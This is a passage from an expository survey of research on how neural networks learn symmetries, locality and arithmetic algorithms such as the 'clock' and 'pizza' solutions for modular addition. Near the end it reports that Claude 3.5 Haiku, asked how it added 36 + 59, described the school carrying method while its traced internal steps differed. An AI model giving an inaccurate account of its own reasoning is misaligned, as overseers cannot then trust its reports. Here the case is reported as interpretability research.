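In all these experiments, the training data included transformed copies of every class. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks can learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to others. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained networks on every class at every angle, except that one class, such as the 5s, had no upright images. A network that had learned from the other nine classes that rotating a digit does not change its identity would recognise an upright 5.

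Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all did much worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but adding more angles did, and the networks succeeded once there were enough. The result for ensembles doesn't apply here because the training set is not closed under rotation.

Perin and Deny explain the failure with kernel regression, which describes very wide networks in lazy training. Suppose there are two digits, A with label +1 and B with label −1, each shown at N angles. The images alternate A, B, A, B around a ring, and the kernel similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. One image is missing from the training set.

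1. Let K be the table of similarities between all 2N images and y the list of their labels. By a standard formula, the error on the missing image is its entry in K⁻¹y divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹.
2. The table looks the same from every point on the ring, so K simply multiplies each wave around the ring by a number, λ.
3. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, which is the fastest possible wave, so K⁻¹y equals y/λ_fast. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all the waves.
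4. The size of the error is therefore 1/λ_fast divided by the average of 1/λ. The prediction has the right sign if this ratio is below 1.

With only two angles, upright and upside down, we can work the formula out by hand. If each image has similarity 1 to itself, s to its own turned copy and d to either image of the other digit, the four values of λ are 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d.

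| Similarity to own turned copy, s | Similarity to the other digit, d | Error | Prediction for a missing A (correct label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | +0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82 |

The second case can easily arise with real digits. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In the training set, B keeps its label when rotated, but kernel regression cannot apply this to A. The images of B only pull the prediction towards −1. Kernel regression therefore succeeds only if the classes are far apart, or if the angles are so close together that the missing image has near neighbours in its own class.

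Real digits don't form a perfect ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K to make it regular. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits, and roughly matched the error of networks of ordinary width. With many images per class, it predicted which datasets would be harder but not the size of the errors.

Building in the right symmetry removes the problem, as in convolutional networks that end by averaging each filter's output over all positions. Every shifted copy of an image then has the same internal description, so some values of λ are zero, the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error for shifted images is zero. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer also failed to extend shifts to a partly seen class, so sharing filters across positions is not enough.

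### Does rich training escape this limit?

Rich training can change the similarity between two images, so a network might in principle learn to treat all rotations of an image as similar. In *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) prove that deep networks can benefit from symmetries that nobody has specified. They write the target as h(g(x)), where g gives equivalent inputs the same value, and the network has to learn both g and h. For a rule that ignores rotation, g(x) can be the squared distance from the origin.

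This helps when g is smooth and reduces many inputs to a few numbers. In one of their experiments, g turned 15 inputs into 3 numbers and had eight derivatives, while h had two. By the formula that best matched their results, ten times as much data cuts the loss to about 32 per cent of its previous value, compared with 62 per cent for a learner that ignores the two-step structure.

The theorem assumes infinite width and that training finds the global minimum of a loss with a penalty on the network's complexity. Finding that minimum is computationally intractable in general, but the experiments showed the benefit with ordinary weight decay. The theorem also covers only error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it shows that a network can need fewer examples because the task is symmetric, but not that a network trained on tilted 5s will recognise an upright one.

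Perin and Deny also object that Jacot and colleagues use a different notion of symmetry, based on directions in the input that do not affect the output. They accept that rich training might extend a symmetry to new classes in some settings. Their own ordinary-width networks could change their features and still failed to do this, but the experiments used standard starting weights and mostly simple images of digits.

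### Symmetry in the starting weights

Starting weights can supply a symmetry that the architecture lacks. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, studied functions of n bits that depend only on how many bits are 1, such as parity. They used an ordinary network with one hidden layer but initialised each hidden unit's input weights to all +1 or all −1. At the start, each unit therefore responds only to the number of 1s, above or below a threshold that varies between units.

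From this start, stochastic gradient descent with small steps provably learns any such function from a number of examples proportional to n, although the network has about n² parameters. A large network started from random weights fitted its training examples of parity but was wrong on about half of new inputs. Large steps undid the benefit of the good start, so the network still fitted the training data but its error on new inputs became large.

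Some tasks remain hard to learn even when the architecture guarantees symmetry. In *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) analysed learners that, like gradient descent, learn about the data only through averages with limited precision. To learn an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n bits that ignores cyclic shifts, such a learner needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n averages, or about 20 trillion for 50 bits. The symmetry can make the 50-bit problem at most about 50 times easier because there are only 50 shifts.

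A larger symmetry helps more. If reordering the 50 bits never changes the function's output, the output depends only on the number of 1s, which has 51 possible values. These results concern whole classes of functions, so a particular shift-symmetric rule may still be easy to learn. On the strip of twelve cells, shift symmetry alone leaves 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible update rules, because a cell's next state could depend on the whole strip in any way. Sixteen of these rules depend only on the cell's two neighbours, so locality eliminates far more possibilities than symmetry does.

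### Local filters in fully connected networks

If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network learns just as well on average. Such a network can therefore learn local filters only if the data or the task distinguishes nearby pixels from distant ones, and often only if training also favours sparse connections.

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) introduced β-lasso, a training method that encourages sparsity by penalising the absolute sizes of the weights and setting small ones to exactly zero. Fully connected networks trained this way on photographs kept mostly local connections. They reached 85.19 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for such networks at the time. *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge in Visual Tasks* (Pellegrini and Biroli, 2022) instead used pruning, repeatedly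 removing a trained network's smallest weights and retraining the rest. The remaining connections were also local and formed patterns like those in convolutional networks.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local filters without pruning. Their networks learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial pattern that differed in how far correlations between pixels extended. When the patterns had sharp edges, the hidden units developed local filters that together covered the input, much like copies of one convolutional filter. When the patterns followed a bell-curve distribution with the same correlations, the filters did not become local.

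The difference arises because the statistics of a shift-symmetric bell-curve pattern depend only on the strengths of its component waves. Each wave extends across the whole input, so these statistics do not lead a network to concentrate on one place. An edge has a definite position, and describing it requires statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time. Natural images are full of edges, but random strips of cells have no correlations, so a network trained on these strips can learn which cells are neighbours only from how the outputs depend on the inputs.

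### Where image generators get their locality

The same question about the source of locality arises for diffusion models that generate images. A model that removed noise as accurately as possible for its training set would compare the whole noisy image with every training image and average the best matches. It could then only reproduce training images. Real models produce new images, so some limit must keep them from this ideal solution.

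*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes the limit to the architecture. With small filters, a convolutional network can do no better than match the patch around each pixel against patches from anywhere in the training images, which produces a mosaic of training patches in new combinations. Kamb and Ganguli calculated this mosaic without training a network, after setting the patch size for each noise level. On four image datasets, the calculation accounted for 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in trained convolutional models' outputs for the median image. The figure was about 77 per cent for a model that also had attention layers, which can connect distant pixels.

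Lukoianov and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from the images. They found that the best linear denoiser, which can use any pixel to estimate any other, is local in much the same way as trained networks, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose each has variance 1, as does the noise added to it. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the best linear estimate of the first is 0.5 times its own noisy value, and the second gets no weight. If their correlation is 0.9, the first gets a weight of 0.37 and the second 0.28. A denoiser therefore uses a neighbour's value when the pixels are correlated, whether or not the architecture favours neighbours.

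Lukoianov and colleagues used these correlations to build a denoiser that matched trained models more closely than the patch-based calculation did. This is good evidence that the data alone can produce locality. Small filters may also contribute, since they would impose locality even on images whose distant pixels were strongly correlated. On ordinary photographs, the architecture and the data lead to the same solution, so their effects are hard to separate.

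### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

Some developers have stopped building symmetry into their models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had rotational symmetry in its architecture, while AlphaFold 3 relies on data augmentation. The usual argument is that a large enough network can learn the symmetry from enough data, and that simpler architectures are easier to scale up.

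Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this argument on simulations of colliding rigid objects. They compared a standard transformer with one that respects rotations, reflections and shifts by design. In one set of experiments, they held computation fixed and varied the training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, each describing one small face of an object's surface. The symmetric transformer needed less data than the standard one, but augmentation largely closed this gap when the standard transformer could make enough passes through the data.

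In another set of experiments, data were practically unlimited and the compute budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The symmetric transformer had a lower error at every budget, by a similar factor each time. However, these budgets count theoretical operations, and the symmetric transformer used its hardware less efficiently. The actual training times of two models with the same budget could differ by as much as a factor of ten.

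Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in rotational symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million examples with about 920 million atoms in total. For each architecture, the error fell as a power of the computation, and the power was larger for architectures with more detailed built-in symmetry. If one error falls as the 0.3 power of computation and another as the 0.4 power, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation divides the first by about 8 and the second by about 16. The advantage also held when they measured training time on identical hardware.

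Built-in symmetry helped at every scale tested in both studies, but their results differ on whether the benefit grows with scale. The studies used different tasks and kinds of network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train standard transformers stably on their task, so they compared networks that pass messages between nearby atoms. Their least constrained network already received relative positions, which remove the effect of shifting a molecule, so the comparison mainly concerns rotation. Their largest models had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor, and both studies used far less computing power than large language models do.

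Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the symmetry by adding a loss penalty for wrong predictions on randomly rotated molecules, but this did not bring the same benefit as a symmetric architecture. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations at test time lowered its error by a constant factor but did not make the error fall faster with scale. For deep linear networks with squared error, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that a symmetric architecture, full augmentation and a symmetry penalty all have the same best solutions. This generally fails for more complicated networks or other losses, and even where it holds, gradient descent may reach those solutions at different speeds.

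## What algorithms do networks find for arithmetic?

Small networks can learn to add numbers modulo p without having the task's full symmetry built in. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how they do it. To add modulo p, we add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by p. A clock face works this way with p = 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The task has two symmetries. Swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged, and raising either number by one raises the answer by one, with p − 1 wrapping around to 0.

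### Numbers on circles

In 2022, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, in small transformers trained on tasks of this kind. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained the model with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

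From the trained weights, they reconstructed this algorithm:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network uses five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each circle, it combines the points for a and b into a point at the sum of their angles. This uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
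3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is right, and adds up the scores from all the circles.

There is no separate step for taking the remainder, because angles wrap round by themselves.

Several tests support this account. Only ten directions of activity in the hidden layer matter for the scores, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers kept only the activity along those directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that activity, the network did worse than uniform guessing. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss, so the remaining 5 per cent was slightly harming performance.

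The sum of cosines has the full symmetry of the task because it depends only on a + b − c. It is also legible, since a person who knows some trigonometry can state and check it. Locality does not help to judge it, because the right answer always depends on both a and b.

### Why more frequencies help

With p = 5, we can work out all the scores by hand. The error is the difference between the right answer and the candidate, modulo 5. We need only two frequencies, because k and 5 − k give the same cosines.

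| Error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Score at k = 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Total | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the nearest wrong ones. Adding the other frequency raises this lead to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The benefit is greater for larger p. With p = 23, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.04, while all eleven give 11.5.

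A preference for large margins favours using every frequency equally. To see why, suppose the network can divide a fixed total weight of 1 among the frequencies.

1. The right answer scores 1 however the network divides the weight, because its cosine is 1 at every frequency.
2. At each frequency, the scores of all p candidates add up to zero, so those of the wrong answers add up to −1. Their average is −1/(p − 1).
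3. The best wrong answer scores at least this average, so the lead is at most 1 + 1/(p − 1).
4. The lead reaches this limit only if all the wrong answers score the same, which requires equal weight on every frequency.

For p = 5 the limit is 1.25, the lead of 2.5 in the table divided between two frequencies. Morwani and colleagues proved a maximum-margin theorem of this kind in 2023 for networks with one hidden layer of squared units. Their theorem uses an unusual measure of the size of the weights, whereas the maximum-margin result for gradient descent uses the ordinary length of the weight vector, so together they do not prove that training must find this solution. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also used only five of the 56 available frequencies.

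### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to track its development during training. They calculated the loss with only the final network's five frequencies left in the output scores, and the training loss with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly for the training examples, although test loss hardly changed. Then the memorised part faded, the squared weights fell sharply, and test loss dropped.

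Test accuracy therefore rose suddenly at the end of a gradual process. The circles had already formed, but the remains of the memorised solution outweighed the scores they produced. Weight decay seems to have driven the change, since the circular solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

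### The clock and the pizza

Adding angles requires multiplication, as the identity in step 2 shows. Attention can multiply because it scales the information from one item by a weight that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention weights, which remove this ability. They concluded that the ordinary transformers used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which they call the clock, and that the others used a different one, the pizza.

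The pizza algorithm starts by taking the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which needs only addition. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to these lines look like slices of pizza. The network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, regardless of its side of the centre. It can do this with an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute.

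The pizza algorithm has trouble when two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On the clock face, 5 is opposite 11 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are exactly at the centre, although the sums are 4 and 10. The pizza algorithm's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Using several circles can help, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

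The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores on single circles, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Both algorithms are legible, but the pizza algorithm is less symmetric. Its score for the right answer stays the same if a and b are swapped or both raised by one, but changes if only a is raised, because that changes a − b. The scores therefore break the symmetry of addition, even though the answers follow it. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used solutions without circles.

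### One algorithm or several?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that networks use the clock in practice. In all the architectures they studied, the input to a typical unit in the first hidden layer was close to cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′), where A and B are the angles of the two numbers. If the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, this sum is the same as

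2 cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2 + φ)

The first factor is how the pizza depends on the distance between a and b. The researchers downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, and examined the units of one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the units' inputs, and the inputs plotted in those dimensions formed the pizza's disc of midpoints.

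This is strong evidence that the two types of network begin the computation in the same way, but their final scores still differ in how much they depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that the distance completely determines the right answer's score. They found 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) go further and describe all these solutions as versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Some units respond only to a remainder of this kind. In a network that adds modulo 66, the response of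 a unit with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 6.

A prime modulus such as 67 has no such exact classes, but a unit with frequency 11 still responds almost equally to 0, 6, 12 and other small multiples of 6, because they are close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groupings.

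McCracken and colleagues also prove how few frequencies are enough. By their formula, six random frequencies modulo 59 have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a quarter of the highest possible score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, twelve are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus, except in fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers, which used every frequency. Adding a layer or a learned representation reduced the number sharply, but they do not know why.

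Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. Their abstract account covers more networks than either the clock or the pizza, but it predicts less about each one. For example, it does not specify how the right answer's score varies with a − b.

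### How spare units make the whole more regular

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how hundreds of units can combine into one regular solution. The network adds two numbers modulo 23 and has 512 hidden ReLU units. Each unit has an input weight for each of the 23 numbers and an output weight for each of the 23 possible answers. It sums the input weights for the two numbers being added, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by its output weights. The network has 23,552 weights but only 529 pairs to learn, and in the main experiments the training set contained all of them.

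After training, the weights followed a simple pattern:

- Each unit's input weights form a cosine wave with one frequency and a shift φ, known as its phase.
- Its output weights form a wave with the same frequency and a phase of 2φ.
- All eleven frequencies occur. Within each frequency, the phases are spread almost evenly round the circle, and the waves have similar heights.

The phase doubles for a trigonometric reason, which is easiest to follow if each unit squares its input. The square of cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) contains a wave in x + y with phase 2φ, so the output weights need the same phase to match it. Here ω is 2π times the frequency divided by 23. Leaving out a constant, the unit then gives candidate answer j the score

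cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the useful one, because it is highest at the right answer and does not depend on φ. The other two terms boost wrong answers, and φ determines which ones. If the phases are evenly spread, these errors cancel when the network adds up the units. He et al. call this majority voting.

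A network with squared units is a good model of the ReLU network. Replacing ReLU with x², x⁴ or |x| after training, without changing any weights, left accuracy at 100 per cent. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the level expected from guessing. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and with balanced phases the contributions from x cancel, leaving only those from |x|.

Three squared units with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough for exact cancellation at one frequency, so 33 would be enough for all eleven. But training starts from random phases and has no step that places three units exactly 60° apart. If the phases are random, averaging n units leaves an error about 1/√n times that of a single unit. That is 58 per cent for three units and 15 per cent for the roughly 46 units per frequency in this network. He and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of training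 with infinitely many units, phases that start evenly spread end evenly spread.

This network therefore becomes more regular as a whole when it has hundreds more units than the rule needs. He and colleagues note that a network can succeed without being very wide, but the phases balance consistently only when there are many units. McCracken and colleagues found a related effect within single units, where traces of a second frequency faded as networks became wider.

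The researchers also built networks of 128 squared units directly from the pattern, keeping every unit the same size and varying the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Balanced phases mattered just as much. With all eleven frequencies but phases covering only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than uniform guessing.

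Even the ideal version shares the pizza algorithm's flaw of scoring some wrong answers above others. For 3 + 5, with all frequencies and balanced phases, the right answer 8 scores 10.5 on a suitable scale. The wrong answers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 4.75 each, and the other twenty score −1. These extra peaks come from the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2). They do not change the answer, but because of them the scores lack the full symmetry of addition.

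### Competition between frequencies

At the start of training, each unit's random weights are a mixture of all eleven frequencies. He et al. derived equations for how the weights change while they are still small, in networks whose units square their input. Under these conditions, each frequency grows independently of the others, and it grows faster the larger it already is and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. The phases also move towards this alignment during training.

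Small initial advantages therefore become decisive. Suppose two frequencies in one unit are both aligned, with suitably balanced input and output weights, and one starts 10 per cent larger than the other. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with. Similarly, in the two-weight example with the sparse solution, the faster-growing weight outgrew the other.

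He and colleagues also trained on 75 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay, which produced grokking in three stages.

1. **Memorisation.** The network fits all its training pairs in about 2,200 steps. It also gets about 70 per cent of the test pairs right, but only those whose mirror image was in the training data. It adds the input weights for x and y, so it cannot distinguish (3, 5) from (5, 3). On the remaining test pairs, its accuracy is zero.
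2. **Rapid generalisation.** The leading frequency in each unit continues to grow, while weight decay removes the others. Test loss falls sharply.
3. **Slow clean-up.** After about 10,000 steps, the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent.

The weights in He and colleagues' network were still growing when test loss dropped, while those in Nanda and colleagues' network were shrinking. The two experiments used different architectures, moduli and shares of the data, so the order of events in grokking probably depends on such details. In both networks, weight decay removed parts of the solution that did not fit the circles.

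### Multiplication in the right coordinates

Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but their weights looked much harder to interpret because they contained every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the researchers' choice of coordinates. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 cycle through 1, 2, 4 and 3, so we can label these numbers with the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The number with exponent 1 is 2, which matches 12 modulo 5.

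Relabelling the numbers by their exponents showed that the network's representation of them contained only a few frequencies and that its units fell into clear groups. The network was multiplying by adding exponents on a circle. The relabelling did not change its weights, so whether a mechanism looks legible depends partly on the language we use to describe it, just as the length of the formula for parity depends on the language we write it in.

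### Permutations and two rival explanations

Arithmetic with permutations is a harder test. A permutation rearranges a list of items, and there are 120 ways to rearrange five. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Swapping the inputs usually changes the answer. Permutations and numbers modulo p both form what mathematicians call groups.

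*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks combine two elements of a group by multiplying matrices. A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For addition modulo p, these matrices can be rotations, because rotating by the angle for a and then the angle for b is the same as rotating by the angle for a + b. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. Each candidate's score is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the right answer scores highest. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so this method extends the cosine scores used for addition.

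Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They argue that each hidden unit tests a simple fact about the answer, such as whether it moves item 1 to place 5. The permutations that do so form a set called a coset.

A unit can test whether two permutations, applied in turn, move item 1 to place 5, and it doesn't need to multiply matrices to do so. The first permutation moves item 1 to some place, and the second moves the item in some place to place 5. The combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places are the same. The unit gives each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for one of the two places from the number for the other. The result is zero when the places match, so the unit stays off. Otherwise the result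 is positive or negative, and two units with opposite signs detect both cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of item and place, identify the answer.

The networks also compute whether the answer is an even or odd permutation, meaning one made from an even or odd number of swaps. The answer is odd when exactly one of the inputs is odd, so this is an XOR. The networks compute it with the same pair of ReLU units that the smallest network uses for the strip of cells.

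Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99 per cent of the hidden units had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most units' inputs were almost constant within each coset. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this, because one unit can then detect a mismatch in either direction.

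### Why both explanations fitted

The two explanations are hard to separate because they can give identical scores. The simplest matrix for a permutation of five items is a five-by-five table with a single 1 in each row and column to mark where each item goes. If the right answer's matrix is multiplied by the inverse of a candidate's, the trace of the product is the number of items that both permutations move to the same place. Scoring by the trace is then the same as counting the coset tests on which the two permutations agree, so the network's scores correlate with traces even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence in *A Toy Model of Universality* fitted the coset explanation equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

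Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the units, but neither had fully explained how the units combine. In their account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors. With five items, for instance, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each unit measures a vector's position along a fixed direction, and the units together cover every pair of vectors in the set. A unit's input weights fit this description exactly when they have both the matrix property and the coset property.

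The new account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof of accuracy. A computer program used the explanation to build an idealised version of each network. It then calculated a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counted the inputs on which a difference of that size could not change the answer. If the explanation is good, this is faster than trying every input and still guarantees high accuracy. For 45 of 100 networks, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time of a full check. For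 about half of the 100, it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have used limits that were too cautious. But the experiments that had supported the coset account were weak evidence too. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. Several accounts can fit the same observations, even when the network is small, the task is fully understood and every input can be listed.

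Where Wu and colleagues' explanation holds, the network's scores have the full symmetry of the task, because they depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one. The solution is also local in a loose sense, since a single coset test needs only one fact about each input. But it is less legible than the circles, because explaining it in full requires some group theory.

The difference between circles and cosets also affects training. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the length of a transformer's internal vectors at 1, so they could carry information only in their direction. When this network learned to add modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together, with no memorisation phase. With the same change, a network trained on permutations of five items fitted its training data but did not generalise in any run. Yildirim concludes that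 the constraint has to match the symmetry of the task.

Making attention uniform also removed the delay for addition. This counts against Yildirim's suggestion that the pizza algorithm relies heavily on memorisation, because Zhong and colleagues found that algorithm in networks with constant attention.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models also learn to add, but they learn from text and are not trained specifically for addition. Ordinary addition does not wrap round, but its last digit follows addition modulo 10. For example, 36 + 59 ends in the same digit as 6 + 9. The method taught in schools uses this fact and is mostly local, since each digit of the answer depends on the two digits in its column and a carry from the column to the right.

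In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three medium-sized language models, including GPT-J, and found that they represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. In an ordinary helix, such as a spring, a point circles as it rises. In the generalised helix, one coordinate rises with the number, while others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, for instance, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5, such as 95. Yildirim cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who had earlier found such periodic features in pretrained language models but not in models trained on arithmetic from scratch.

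Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly mechanism in several models, again including GPT-J. Each of the units that mattered most for arithmetic responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range or the result having a certain remainder, and then raised the scores of the matching answers. No single unit was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor memorisation.

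These accounts may be partly compatible. A unit that responds to results ending in 5 could be reading a position on the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to a range could be reading the coordinate for size. As with permutations, one team started from the overall geometry and the other from single units. The teams disagree about whether the parts together should be called an algorithm. If they should not, the solution is legible only piece by piece, because each heuristic can be stated in a sentence but the whole list is too long to apply by hand. Units tied to particular ranges also break the symmetry of addition, because adding 100 to a number activates a different set of them.

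In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together, the estimate and the last digit determine the sum. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only possibility that ends in 5. The last-digit path is local and works the same way whatever the tens digits are. The estimating path uses both numbers in full, but only approximately, and takes the place of carrying.

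When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. The answer was right, and the method it described is a correct and legible rule for addition, but the researchers had traced different steps inside the model. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had separately learned to do addition through training on predicting the next word.

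These language models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026. Current models can also write out intermediate steps or run a program to do the sum, in which case the visible steps are part of the calculation.

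## Are the insides of trained networks orderly or tangled?

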